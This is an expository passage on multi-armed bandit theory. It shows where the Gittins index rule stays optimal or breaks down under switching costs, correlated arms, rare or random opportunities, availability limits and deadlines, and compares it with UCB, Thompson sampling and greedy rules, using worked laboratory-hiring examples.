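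These proofs rule out an index that is always exactly right, but an index may still come close. In the example, the wrong choice reduces the total by 0.012, or about 2 percent. If the head uses the ordinary Gittins index and ignores the fees when choosing, the loss is at most the discounted total of the fees the head actually pays, because no policy can earn more with fees than the index rule earns without them. This amount is small if the rule seldom calls for a switch.

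A more refined approach, proposed by Asawa and Teneketzis in 1996, gives each record two indices: a continuation index, equal to the Gittins index, for when the agent is already in use, and a switching index for when the head would have to bring the agent in. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* reports that the two indices only partly describe optimal policies, and that computing both by the original method takes eight times as much arithmetic as computing the continuation index alone. The paper offers a faster method.

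A cost that arises only the first time an agent is used does no harm to the theorem. Banks and Sundaram note that Weitzman had found an optimal index for a closely related problem with costs of this kind. The head can simply subtract the fee from the payoff of the first trial. For a newcomer with a revealing trial and a one-off fee of c, the index becomes

(ph − (1 − β)c) / (1 − β(1 − p)).

With p = 0.3, h = 1 and β = 0.95, a fee of 1 lowers the newcomer's index from 0.896 to 0.746, below the veteran's 0.85. The index should therefore include initial training, but it cannot account exactly for resetting the instrument at every change of user.

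### Agents whose types are linked

When agents share a background, a trial of one can change the head's belief about the others. Suppose a junior researcher and two seniors all trained in the same new technique, which works on this instrument with probability 0.3. If it works, each senior yields 10 per slot and the junior yields 4. If it does not, the junior yields nothing, but a senior's more ambitious experiment damages the instrument, for a loss of 20. A veteran who uses an older technique always yields 5, and β = 0.9.

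Computed separately, the indices are 5 for the veteran, 4.32 for each senior and 3.24 for the junior. The index rule therefore gives every slot to the veteran, for a discounted total of 50. Trying a senior first would give

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−20 + 0.9 × 50) = 47.5,

so the rule is right to prefer the veteran to the seniors. But trying the junior first, and then using a senior if the technique works and the veteran if it does not, gives

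0.3 × (4 + 0.9 × 100) + 0.7 × (0 + 0.9 × 50) = 59.7.

The best choice for the first slot is the junior, who has the lowest index. Even at their best, the junior yields less than the veteran, and the head will never use them again. Their trial is valuable only because it shows, with little loss, whether the seniors are worth using.

Weber's proof fails here because a senior's prospects can improve while waiting. If charges were based on the separate indices, the head would pay 3.24 for the junior's trial and then, if the technique worked, only 4.32 per slot for a senior who yields 10. The expected profit is 13.3, whereas with independent types it could not exceed zero.

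The link matters only while the shared cause is uncertain. Once the junior's trial has settled whether the technique works, the head can no longer learn about one agent from another's trials, and the index rule is optimal again. The rule would be optimal from the start if the head already knew how reliable the technique was and the remaining differences between the researchers were independent. While the shared cause is uncertain, the head's calculation has to account for what trials of several agents can reveal about it, which brings back part of the growth in computation that indices avoid.

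A link between agents can also make the problem easier. In a case studied by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, two agents' chances of success add up to 1, and the myopic rule is optimal. Between these extremes, an index can still be a useful approximation. Scully and Terenin apply one to Bayesian optimization, a search for the best setting of a process that is expensive to test. The results of different settings are usually correlated, so the Gittins rule is no longer optimal, but they report that it performs well in practice.

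## Opportunities that come rarely but never run out

The theorem assumes a slot in every period. Suppose instead that another department has first claim on the instrument, and each month a slot comes free for the laboratory with probability q, regardless of what happened before or who is waiting. The head cannot save an unused slot for later, and the researchers do not change between slots. Trials are now scarcer, but the index rule is still optimal, and only the discount factor changes.

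### The discount from one opportunity to the next

Let δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 at the next opportunity. A month from now, the opportunity arrives with probability q, and the payoff is then worth 1. Otherwise the head is in the same position as today, and the payoff is again worth δ. Since a month has passed either way,

δ = β[q + (1 − q)δ], which gives δ = βq / (1 − β(1 − q)).

The waits are independent of one another, so a payoff of 1 is worth δ² at the second opportunity from now and δⁿ at the nth. The waits also do not depend on who got the earlier slots or how well they did, so the expected total of any plan is r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …, where rₙ is the plan's expected payoff at the nth opportunity from now. This is the original problem with δ in place of β. If the head counts time in opportunities instead of months, every condition of the theorem holds, and the best plan is to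 give each slot to the agent with the highest Gittins index, calculated with δ.

With β = 0.95 and q = 0.1, δ is 0.095/0.145 = 0.655. For the newcomer with a revealing trial, p = 0.3 and h = 1, the index falls from 0.896 to 0.3/(1 − 0.655 × 0.7) = 0.554. A veteran worth 0.7 ranked below the newcomer when slots came every month, but now ranks above. When a slot comes free, using the veteran in every slot is worth 0.7/(1 − δ) = 2.03, and trying the newcomer first is worth 1.80. A head who kept using the monthly index would choose the newcomer and get 11 percent less than by using the veteran.

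The table shows the same newcomer at other frequencies, with β = 0.95 throughout. The third column is 1/(1 − δ), the discounted number of slots including the present one.

| Chance of a slot each month | Adjusted factor δ | Discounted number of slots | Newcomer's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 20 | 0.896 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 10.5 | 0.818 |
| 0.25 | 0.826 | 5.75 | 0.711 |
| 0.1 | 0.655 | 2.9 | 0.554 |
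| 0.01 | 0.160 | 1.19 | 0.338 |

The present slot counts in full, but the later slots are worth only 19q, down from 19 when they came every month. The head can use what is learned today only in those later slots, so exploration is worth less when opportunities are rarer. The newcomer ranks below the veteran worth 0.7 once q falls below about 0.23. As q approaches 0, the newcomer's index approaches the expected type of 0.3, and the index rule becomes the myopic rule.

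The ranking of agents who succeed or fail can also change with how often slots come. In *On Learning and Information Acquisition with Respect to Future Availability of Alternatives*, Yamazaki (2008) tabulates indices at these adjusted discount factors for β = 0.9, in connection with a related problem. If a slot comes every month, an agent with no record has an index of 0.703 and ranks above an agent with nine successes and five failures, whose index is 0.668. If a slot comes every other month on average, the agent with no record ranks lower, at 0.650 against 0.654. If a slot comes one month in ten on average, the indices are 0.553 and 0.633, close to the agents' expected types of 0.5 and 0.625.

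The discounted number of later slots is qβ/(1 − β), so greater patience (a higher β) can offset rarer slots (a lower q). At β = 0.995 and q = 0.1, the discount factor between slots, δ, is 0.952, and the head should explore about as much as one with β = 0.95 and a slot every month. A laboratory that gets one slot a year therefore has no reason to give up on newcomers if it expects to run for decades and cares about its later results.

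The head also never has to adjust the indices for time spent waiting. After a year without a slot, the chance of one next month is still q, and the ranking is unchanged. Slots never run out, whereas they would under a cap. But the ranking would shift if the head had to estimate q. A long wait would then suggest that slots are rarer than the head had thought, which would lower δ and violate the theorem's condition of constant discounting.

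The argument holds for any random wait W between opportunities, not just a fixed monthly chance, as long as successive waits are independent and have the same distribution. δ is then the average of β^W. If a slot came exactly every ten months, δ would be 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 and the newcomer's index would be 0.516, slightly lower than with random arrivals at the same average rate. Irregular arrivals slightly favour exploration because discounting makes the gain from an early slot larger than the loss from an equally late one.

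Long waits make it harder to defend the assumption that waiting agents do not change, because researchers have more time to get out of practice or leave.

### Commitments of random length

Sometimes opportunities are rare because the decision-maker is committed to the last choice. A firm that backs one of several competing technologies may tie up its suppliers and factories for a period it cannot predict. Noba, Pérez and colleagues (2026) analyse this situation in *Continuous-Time Multi-Armed Bandits Under Random Intervention Times*. Once selected, an agent stays in use for a random time before the decision-maker can choose again, and the other agents do not change in the meantime. The distribution of that time may differ between agents, but it does not depend on how the agent is doing.

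The Gittins rule is still optimal. Noba and colleagues credit this result to Varaiya, Walrand and Buyukkoc, who established it in 1985 without computing the index. If the times have the same distribution for every agent, the problem reduces to the one above, with one δ for everyone. If they differ, each agent has its own δ, and the index is a payoff per unit of time. For a newcomer whose first trial reveals the type when it ends, the index is ph/(1 − δ(1 − p)), using that newcomer's δ. Suppose one newcomer needs the instrument for a month at a time and another for ten months, with β = 0.95 a month. If both have p = 0.3 and h = 1, their indices are 0.896 and 0.516, respectively. Even if the second had p = 0.5, its index would be only 0.714. The head should start with the newcomer who needs one month, because a failed trial then takes up one month instead of ten.

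Noba and colleagues study agents with a state, such as a technology's production cost, that changes while the agent is in use. The payoff rises as the state improves. The best stopping rule for calculating the index is then to keep the agent until the first intervention at which its state is no better than at the start. If interventions are rare, the state may become much worse than that before the decision-maker can act. More frequent interventions limit this loss and so raise the index.

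When the times between interventions are exponentially distributed, with an average of λ interventions per unit of time, the index approaches the immediate payoff as λ falls to zero. As λ grows, the index rises towards that of a decision-maker who can switch at any instant. This convergence has been proved for Lévy processes, whose changes over non-overlapping periods of equal length are independent and identically distributed, under mild conditions on the payoffs and the jumps. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/λ if the state's total movement up and down in a finite time is finite. If that total is infinite, as with Brownian motion, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√λ, so halving the bound on the gap takes four times as many interventions.

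In simulations of five models with up to eight agents, the index for random interventions earned more in every setting than the rule it was compared with, which was the myopic rule in three models and the continuous-time index in the other two. The differences were statistically significant. In four of the models, however, the more volatile agents started in worse states. Such agents have low immediate payoffs but a large chance of improvement, so the myopic rule is likely to choose badly. The simulations therefore show that the adjustment matters, but not how much it would matter in a typical problem.

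In a workshop with several machines that break down at random, the number of opportunities varies from period to period. In *The performance of index-based policies for bandit problems with stochastic machine availability*, Dunn and Glazebrook (2001) obtain performance guarantees for rules based on Gittins indices in this case, and show that some of them become optimal in the limit as the decision-maker grows more patient.

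### Agents who are sometimes unavailable

The result is different if slots come every month but particular researchers are sometimes away. A missing slot delays everybody equally, whereas an absent researcher misses a slot that somebody else can use. The order in which the head gives researchers slots then affects who will still be available later.

Suppose the laboratory has only the newcomer with p = 0.3 and h = 1, who is always present, and a visitor who will certainly yield 0.5 but leaves at the end of the month. The discount factor is 0.95. If the head tries the newcomer now, the expected total is 0.3 × 20 = 6, because nobody can take over if the newcomer fails. If the head uses the visitor now and tries the newcomer next month, the expected total is 0.5 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.2. The visitor should therefore go first, even though the newcomer's index of 0.896 is higher than the visitor's 0.5.

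The index is misleading here because it is calculated as if the visitor, the known agent, would still be available if the newcomer failed. If the visitor were staying, trying the newcomer first would be worth 12.65, compared with 10 for using the visitor every month. But the visitor is leaving, so the head loses that fallback whatever happens, and postponing the newcomer loses only 5 percent of 6, or 0.3.

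No other index can solve this problem. If a third agent is known to yield 0.6 and is always present, the head should try the newcomer before this agent and use this agent before the visitor. Any index that gets both choices right must rank the newcomer above the visitor, which is wrong when those two are the only candidates. Letting the index depend on how often each agent is available does not help, because the conflict comes from which other agents are present.

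*Index Policies for Discounted Bandit Problems with Availability Constraints* (Dayanik, Powell and Yamazaki, 2008) proves that no index rule is optimal in every problem of this kind. Its counterexample involves no learning. One agent is always present and yields 1 in its first trial, 100 in its second and 10 in every later one. The other yields 40 and is present today, but is present in each later period only with probability 0.01. With a discount factor of β = 0.7, the first agent's index is at least (1 + 0.7 × 100)/1.7 = 41.76, so the index rule starts with that agent and earns 87.8 in total. Using the second agent today and following the index rule afterwards earns 101.5, because delaying the 100 by one period loses only a modest amount, while the 40 will probably not be available again.

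### An index that allows for absence

Dayanik and colleagues nevertheless propose an index for agents who come and go, a case of the Whittle index, which extends the Gittins index to agents who change while they wait. As before, the head compares the uncertain agent with a known agent who is always present. The head uses the known agent while the uncertain one is away, so any gain over retiring comes in months when the uncertain agent is present. If the uncertain agent is present with probability θ each month, the wait between those months has the same distribution as the wait between rare opportunities. Yamazaki shows that the availability index is therefore the Gittins index at a discount factor of βθ/(1 − β(1 − θ)), the same formula as for δ.

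The newcomer with p = 0.3 and h = 1 who is present one month in ten thus has an index of 0.554 at β = 0.95, even if there is a slot every month. If the newcomer is present today and the alternative is a veteran worth 0.7 a month, using the veteran throughout is worth 14. Trying the newcomer today is worth 13.77, because even an excellent newcomer would replace the veteran in only one later month out of ten. If the newcomer were always present, the trial would be worth 15.31. As θ rises to 1, the availability index approaches the Gittins index, and as θ falls to 0, it approaches the immediate payoff.

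The availability index takes into account that learning about somebody is less useful if they are seldom present, but not that the head should use such a person while there is a chance. The visitor's index is 0.5 no matter how soon the visitor is leaving. Even so, Dayanik and colleagues also prove that no other index rule does at least as well in every problem and better in some.

In practice the loss may be small. Yamazaki simulated three agents with uniform priors on their success rates at β = 0.9, one of them always present and the other two present with various probabilities. Both the availability index and the ordinary Gittins index, applied to whoever was present, came within 2.5 percent of an upper bound on the best possible total. Absence lowered the total much more than the choice of rule did. The total was 6.54 when all three agents were always present and 5.19 when two of them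 were present only a tenth of the time, barely above the 5 that the head could expect from using the one that was always present every time.

The two rules differ more when there are many agents. Dayanik and colleagues simulated 36 agents with one trial per period. When half the agents were always present and the others were present half the time, the availability index earned 7.03 and the Gittins index 6.63. When a third were always present, a third were present 70 percent of the time and a third 30 percent, the totals were 7.03 and 6.45, a difference of 9 percent. Part of this advantage may come from how the Gittins rule broke ties. All the agents started with the same record, so the rule chose at random among those present and often gave early trials to agents who would seldom return. Breaking ties in favour of the agents present most often might recover some of the loss. The simulations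 do not show how close either rule came to the optimum with so many agents.

*Constrained Restless Bandits for Dynamic Scheduling in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports results for agents who also change while they wait. With about ten agents, a Whittle index rule was nearly optimal and did better than the myopic rule, while with about fifteen, both rules were close to optimal.

Sometimes the decision-maker can pay to bring an agent back. Dayanik and colleagues also consider agents who break down and need repair, such as an energy supplier whose deliveries stop because of a conflict. Switching costs are a special case, in which an agent breaks down as soon as it is out of use and the cost of repair is the cost of switching back to it. Again no index rule is always optimal, but an index that allows for repairs avoids the worst mistakes. They compared it with a rule that never repairs anybody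 and a rule that follows the Gittins index and ignores breakdowns. They used ten agents, each with an even chance of breaking down in any period. When repairs cost 0.5 and always worked, the repair index earned 3.60, the no-repair rule 2.02 and the Gittins rule 3.61. When repairs cost 1 and worked only half the time, the repair index earned 1.91, the no-repair rule 2.01 and the Gittins rule 0.59.

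## A fixed number of trials in which every result counts

The Gittins rule remains optimal when opportunities are rare, as long as they never run out. Suppose instead that the laboratory will lose the instrument after exactly two more slots, and that the results of both count equally. The head has three candidates. A has a 0.1 probability of being a type that yields 370 in every slot, and otherwise always yields nothing. B has a 0.5 probability of being a type that yields 100 in every slot, and otherwise always yields nothing. C is a veteran who always yields 51. A single trial of A or B reveals that candidate's type.

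The index is still the payoff λ of a known agent that would make the head indifferent between using that agent and trying the unknown one, but now there are only two slots to fill. Using the known agent twice yields 2λ. Trying A yields 740 with probability 0.1. Otherwise it yields nothing, and the head gets λ from the known agent in the second slot, so the average total is 74 + 0.9λ. This equals 2λ when λ = 74/1.1 = 67.3. For B, the equation 100 + 0.5λ = 2λ gives 66.7, and C's index is 51, so the index rule starts with A.

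If A fails, one slot is left, and C's certain 51 is slightly better than B's expected 50. The same goes for the last slot if the head starts with B and B fails. The expected totals are

A first: 0.1 × 740 + 0.9 × 51 = 119.9

B first: 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 51 = 125.5.

Using C twice yields 102. The index rule therefore picks the wrong agent and loses 5.6, or about 4.5 percent.

Now suppose that the slots have no fixed end and the discount factor is 0.5. This is equivalent to a laboratory that has an even chance of losing the instrument after each slot, so it still expects two slots on average. The Gittins indices are 37/0.55 = 67.3 for A, 50/0.75 = 66.7 for B and 51 for C, the same numbers as before. This time starting with A is right:

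A, then B, then C: 74 + 0.45 × 100 + 0.45 × 0.25 × 102 = 130.5

B, then A, then C: 100 + 0.25 × 74 + 0.25 × 0.45 × 102 = 130.0.

A and B bring in 74 and 100 on average if the head keeps them when they are good, and using C for ever is worth 102. The factor 0.45 is the 0.9 chance that A fails times the discount of 0.5, and 0.25 is the corresponding factor for B. The last term is the same in both lines, so only the loss from waiting matters. Trying A first shrinks B's contribution from 100 to 45, a loss of 55, while trying B first shrinks A's from 74 to 18.5, a loss of 55.5.

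With exactly two slots, the newcomer who does not go first never gets a turn. In the charge proof that turn is only postponed, but here the deadline cancels it. The head should therefore compare how much each newcomer would add to the 102 from C. A would add 74 − 1.1 × 51 = 17.9 and B would add 100 − 1.5 × 51 = 23.5. The index shows only how much the known agent would have to yield for this gain to be zero. A is the better start only if the known agent yields between 65 and 67.3. With three slots both newcomers can have a turn, and the index rule is right again, since starting with A is worth 224 and starting with B is worth 210.

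The index rule can also fail without long shots or revealing trials. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives an example with two trials, two uncertain agents and normally distributed results. The belief about one agent has mean 0 and variance 1, and the belief about the other has variance 1/2. The index rule chooses the second agent when the mean of that belief is above 0.082, but the best plan does so only above 0.116. Between these values, the rule loses up to about 11 percent of the expected total. It explores too little here, whereas in the laboratory it gambled on the long shot.

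### Why the discounting has to be constant

A deadline breaks the condition of constant discounting, which Berry and Fristedt proved essential to the theorem, because every payoff has weight 1 up to the deadline and 0 afterwards. Let R be the share of the total remaining weight that falls after the current trial. For a newcomer with a revealing trial, the indifference equation then gives

index = ph / (1 − (1 − p)R).

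Under constant discounting, R equals β at every trial, so an agent who waits keeps the same index. When the number of trials is fixed and m are left, R is (m − 1)/m, which falls to zero at the last trial. R stays constant only under constant discounting, where each trial's weight is the same fraction of the one before.

The order of the agents can change when R changes, even if their records stay the same. A ranks above B when R is above 0.49, so A is just ahead with two slots left and behind with one. A decision-maker who does not know the deadline may still be able to use the theorem. If the process has the same chance of ending after each trial it reaches, the uncertainty has the same effect as a constant discount factor.

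### An index that falls as trials run out

Bradt, Johnson and Karlin solved the case of one uncertain and one known agent in 1956, and this case has an exact index even under a deadline. Suppose a plan uses the known agent now and the uncertain agent later. The head could move the known agent's trial to the end, start with the uncertain agent and otherwise follow the same plan, with the same expected total. So if the uncertain agent is ever worth trying, it is worth trying at once, and a switch to the known agent can be permanent.

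The head can then compute the index by calibration, as for the Gittins index, but with β = 1 and working backward from the deadline, when nothing more can be gained. Equivalently, the index with m slots left is the highest average payoff per trial that any stopping rule can achieve within m trials.

Take a newcomer with a uniform prior. With one slot left the index is 1/2. With two left, the best rule stops after a failure and continues after a success. The expected payoff is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6 over an expected 1.5 trials, so the index is 5/9, or 0.556. With three left it is 0.591. Villar and colleagues tabulate it for longer series:

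| Record | 80 trials left | 40 trials left | 1 trial left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0.8558 | 0.8107 | 0.5000 |
| 1 success | 0.9002 | 0.8698 | 0.6667 |
| 1 failure | 0.6803 | 0.6199 | 0.3333 |
| 1 success, 2 failures | 0.6552 | 0.6067 | 0.4000 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.6380 | 0.6075 | 0.5000 |

A newcomer should get a trial ahead of a veteran worth 0.85 when 80 trials are left, but not when 40 are left. In the last two rows, the agent with the shorter record ranks higher with 80 trials left, as it does under the Gittins index at β = 0.99. It ranks lower with 40 left because too few trials remain to make up for its lower expected type.

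For a newcomer with a revealing trial, the index with m slots left is phm/(1 + p(m − 1)), which equals the Gittins index at a discount factor of 1 − 1/m. If p = 0.3 and h = 1, the index is 0.896 with 20 slots left, 0.811 with ten, 0.682 with five and 0.3 with one. The head should try this newcomer instead of a veteran worth 0.85 only if at least 14 slots remain. Because the index falls as slots run out, a laboratory that is losing its instrument should try newcomers early.

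### Using the index with several uncertain agents

With two or more uncertain agents, the falling index is only a heuristic, as the laboratory with two slots shows. In *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2005), Niño-Mora gives it a theoretical basis by treating the agents as restless, because the number of trials left falls even while an agent waits. He proves that a Whittle index always exists in this case. To compute it, he starts with the last period, where the index is the immediate payoff, and uses the results for each horizon to shorten the calculation for the next. In his examples the index comes close to the Gittins index within about ten periods, but those examples have discounting and few states.

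The index has to be stored for every combination of successes, failures and trials left. Jacko points out that for two agents this saves only one dimension compared with computing the optimal plan. He considers the index preferable only from about 1,000 trials, and then mainly for simulation or practical use. The index is therefore useful mainly with more than two agents.

The loss from using the index rule seems to be small. In Niño-Mora's preliminary experiments, it stayed within "reasonably small limits". Lattimore compared the rule with the optimal plan for two agents and 2,000 trials with normally distributed results, and found the two nearly indistinguishable. Neither test covers the case most like the laboratory's, which has several agents and only a handful of trials, so that one mistaken choice affects a large part of the total.

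### Regret and the long run

All of these rules need a prior. A different line of work, which goes back to Robbins, asks how well a rule performs for each possible set of types instead of on average over a belief. Its measure is *regret*, the expected shortfall compared with using the best agent in every trial. If agent i falls short of the best agent by Δᵢ per trial, and the rule gives agent i an average of Tᵢ trials, then

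regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ Tᵢ.

In 1985 Lai and Robbins found a limit on how slowly regret can grow. They considered rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of trials n, whatever the agents' types. Suppose an inferior agent succeeds with probability θ and the best agent with probability θ*. In the long run, such a rule must give the inferior agent at least about (ln n)/d trials, where

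d = θ ln(θ/θ*) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − θ*)).

The logarithm arises because an agent who looks inferior might be the best one and have had a run of bad luck. Dropping the best agent by mistake would lower the expected result in nearly all n trials, so the chance of this mistake must shrink roughly as 1/n. Each trial of the inferior agent multiplies the odds of the mistake by about e⁻ᵈ, so it takes (ln n)/d trials to bring them down to 1/n.

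This limit is of little use for short series. For success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives 26 trials of the inferior agent when n is only 10. For rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and n = 148, it gives 61 trials and a regret of 12. When Villar and colleagues simulated this second case, the finite-horizon index rule gave the inferior treatment to only 16.5 of the 148 patients on average, for a regret of 3.3. These results are consistent with the theorem, which describes growth as n increases without end. Jacko finds that the regret of the optimal two-agent plan does not rise over some ranges of n, such as 660 to 1,200 trials when the success rates are 0.7 and 0.9.

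### Upper confidence bounds

The best-known rules with logarithmic regret rank agents by an *upper confidence bound*, or UCB, which is an optimistic estimate of the agent's type. A version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002 uses

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of trials the agent has had and t is the number all agents have had together. This is an index in nearly the strict sense, since it uses the agent's own record and a clock that everybody shares. It needs neither a prior nor a deadline. But the bonus for a waiting agent rises as t grows, whereas the learning component of a finite-horizon index shrinks to zero by the last trial.

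In a short series, the bonus can outweigh the observed results. Suppose one agent has succeeded in all 14 of its trials and another has failed in both of its two. Adding the bonus to each agent's success rate gives bounds of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 and 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, so the rule gives the next trial to the agent that failed both times, even if it is the last trial. With uniform priors, the chance that this agent is the better one is 1 in 816.

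Jacko measured regret for two agents and between 120 and 2,400 trials. The standard rule and a version that halves the 2 under the square root both had five to ten times the regret of the optimal plan. Reducing the 2 to 0.18 lowered this to about twice the optimal regret, but the guarantees do not cover a value that low.

Lattimore shows that the finite-horizon index has guarantees of the same kind. With normal results and a flat prior, its regret is at most a constant times Σᵢ (ln n/Δᵢ + Δᵢ), the same order as for UCB. The index rule is therefore safe in the long run for every set of types, not just on average over the prior. In his simulations with two, five and ten agents and 1,000 or 10,000 trials, it clearly beat both UCB and Thompson sampling.

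These guarantees are nearly uninformative when each agent gets only a few trials. Lattimore also proves a bound on the loss that holds however small the differences between the agents are. Its main term is a constant times √(kn ln n), for k agents and n trials. With 20 agents and 100 trials, the square root alone is 96, while no rule can lose more than 100 if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. His closed-form approximation to the index is also inaccurate when few trials remain. For a belief with variance 1 and unit noise, it gives a learning component of 2.3 with 1,000 trials left but zero with 20 or fewer, although the exact value is 0.195 with only two left.

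The prior also matters more in a short series. Lattimore proves that the index rule recovers in the long run even from a badly chosen normal prior, but expects a large loss in the meantime if the prior favours one agent over another. New data soon correct a poor prior in ordinary forecasting, but here the prior determines who gets trials, so an agent it ranks low may produce no data.

### Thompson sampling

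*Thompson sampling*, proposed in 1933, chooses agents using random draws. Before each trial, the decision-maker draws one value from the belief about each agent's type and uses the agent with the highest draw. Each agent therefore gets the trial with the probability that it is the best. The agent with two failures in the example above would get the next trial once in 816 times, so Thompson sampling avoids UCB's mistake. Each draw depends only on the belief about that agent, so the rule resembles an index rule with random indices.

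Thompson sampling does not depend on how many trials are left. If a newcomer with a uniform prior competes with a veteran worth 0.85, the newcomer gets the slot with probability 0.15 at every stage until a trial changes the record. The best plan is to try the newcomer if 80 slots are left, but not if 40 are left. Random choice has other advantages, especially in medicine, where it makes treatment assignments harder for doctors to guess or influence.

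Villar and colleagues compared the rules on 148 patients and two treatments with success rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Giving every patient the better treatment would produce 74 successes on average.

| Rule | Average successes | Patients on the better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon index | 70.7 | 88% |
| Gittins index, β = 0.99 | 70.2 | 86% |
| Myopic rule | 67.8 | 78% |
| UCB | 66.0 | 72% |
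| Thompson sampling | 64.9 | 69% |
| Equal randomisation | 59.2 | 50% |

The Gittins index does almost as well as the index designed for the deadline, which suggests that the exact form of the horizon matters little with this many trials. The myopic rule beats UCB and Thompson sampling on average but is riskier than the two index rules. Its number of successes has a standard deviation of 12, compared with about 7 or 8 for theirs, because it sometimes settles on the inferior treatment. The figure for Thompson sampling is probably too low for the original method, because Villar and colleagues used a modified version that allocates patients almost equally at the start and never relies fully on the probabilities.

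### More agents than the trials can cover

All the rules so far assume that the decision-maker has enough trials to learn something about everybody. If a head has 100 slots and 200 applicants, even one trial each is impossible. The head must then decide how many people to try before settling on somebody.

A simple case gives a clear answer. Suppose that each newcomer's payoff per slot is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and one trial reveals it. With m slots left, using a known agent yields mλ. Trying a newcomer yields 1/2 now and the better of the two agents in the other m − 1 slots, which is (1 + λ²)/2 per slot on average. Setting the totals equal gives

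index = √m / (√m + 1).

With 100 slots left, the head should keep trying newcomers until one yields at least 10/11, or 0.909, which takes about 11 attempts. The threshold falls to 0.833 with 25 slots left and 0.667 with four. The number of people worth trying is roughly the square root of the number of slots. The index rule is optimal here despite the deadline because the newcomers are all alike, so it does not matter which of them go untried, and because the threshold only falls, so anyone who meets it once will continue to meet it.

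A similar square root appears when results are only successes and failures. In *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms*, Berry, Chen and colleagues (1997) studied an unlimited supply of agents with uniformly distributed success rates. They showed that over a long series of n trials, the lowest achievable number of failures is between √(2n) and 2√n. One rule that achieves 2√n is to drop each agent at its first failure until one succeeds √n times in a row, then use that agent for the remaining trials. An agent achieves a run of k successes with probability 1/(k + 1), so the search produces about k failures. The chosen agent then fails about once in k trials, adding about n/k failures. The sum k + n/k is smallest at k = √n, where it equals 2√n. For 10,000 trials that is about 200 failures, compared with 5,000 from picking agents at random.

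Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, study a finite number of agents. They prove that with k agents and n trials, regret must be at least of the order of k or √n, whichever is smaller. When k exceeds √n, standard UCB explores too much, because trying every agent even once adds regret of order k. The remedy is to pick about √n agents at random and ignore the rest. With 100 trials and 50 agents, this leaves 40 agents untried.

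Bayati and colleagues also find that a greedy rule does surprisingly well. It tries each agent in the sample once and from then on always uses the one with the best average so far. In their simulations with normal noise and uniformly distributed types, it did better than UCB and Thompson sampling, even when these also used only a sample of the agents. The rule is less likely to get stuck with a poor agent when there are many agents, because a poor agent's average soon falls below that of another who has done well, and at least one of the many good agents is likely never to have a bad spell. When each trial is a success or a failure, they prove that greedy choice among about √n agents has the lowest possible order of regret, apart from logarithmic factors. Their guarantee for other kinds of payoff is weaker. Jedor and Louëdec (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion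 and add that the greedy rule's theoretical disadvantage is smaller over shorter series of trials.

This result depends on the initial round of trials. A myopic rule that starts from a uniform prior instead compares the current agent with an untried newcomer, whose expected type is 0.5. If the rule stays with the current agent in a tie, it keeps any agent with at least as many successes as failures. An agent with a success rate of 0.6 then has a one in three chance of keeping the slot forever, no matter how many better candidates are waiting.

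The result also depends on good agents being common. Bayati and colleagues assume that the share of agents within a small distance ε of the best possible type is proportional to ε, as it is for a uniform distribution. The best of ten randomly chosen agents is then likely to be close to the best possible type. If one agent in a thousand is outstanding and the others are ordinary, a random ten will almost certainly miss the outstanding one. Any rule limited to 100 trials will probably miss it too, unless it has information from outside the trials about whom to try.

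## Trials used only to choose one agent: a cost per trial against a cap on trials

The head of the laboratory now uses the slots only to choose one agent for a permanent post, so only the value of the final appointment counts. Of two newcomers, X would be worth 100 in the post with probability 0.3, and Y would be worth 200 with probability 0.1. Otherwise each would be worth nothing. One trial of a newcomer reveals its type. The head can also appoint a known agent, the fallback, without a trial. An exact index exists for this problem if each trial costs money, but not if trials are free and limited to a fixed number.

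### A cost for each trial

Let each trial cost 5, with no limit on their number. If the best agent found so far is worth z, trying X improves the appointment by 0.3 × (100 − z) on average, and the trial is worth its price as long as this exceeds 5. The *reservation value* of a newcomer is the z at which the gain and the cost are equal. For an agent worth h with probability p and a trial that costs c,

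p(h − z) = c, which gives z = h − c/p.

X's reservation value is 100 − 5/0.3 = 83.3, and Y's is 200 − 5/0.1 = 150. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman proved that the best plan is to try agents in descending order of reservation value, and to stop once the best agent found so far is worth more than the reservation value of every untried agent. Scully and Terenin study Weitzman's box problem and treat the reservation value as the Gittins index of an unopened box, because it is again the value of a known alternative that leaves the decision-maker indifferent.

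Y therefore goes first whatever the fallback is worth, unless it is worth more than 150, in which case nobody gets a trial. With a fallback of 40, the expected totals are

Y first: −5 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × (−5 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40) = 62.7

Trying X first gives an expected value of −5 + 0.3 × (−5 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 100) + 0.7 × (−5 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 40) = 62.2.

Even if X goes first and succeeds, the head should still try Y, who might be worth twice as much. Y therefore gets a trial in either order, but X doesn't need one if Y goes first and succeeds. Starting with Y saves the fee of 5 with probability 0.1, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.5. This difference is the same for every fallback below 83.3, so the order never depends on the fallback.

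Ranking the agents by expected type or by the gain from a single trial would put X ahead of Y instead. X's expected type is 30 and Y's is 20. With a fallback of 40, one trial of X adds 18 − 5 = 13 and one trial of Y adds 16 − 5 = 11. Looking only one trial ahead loses little here, but Scully and Terenin cite an example by Singla in which it does arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

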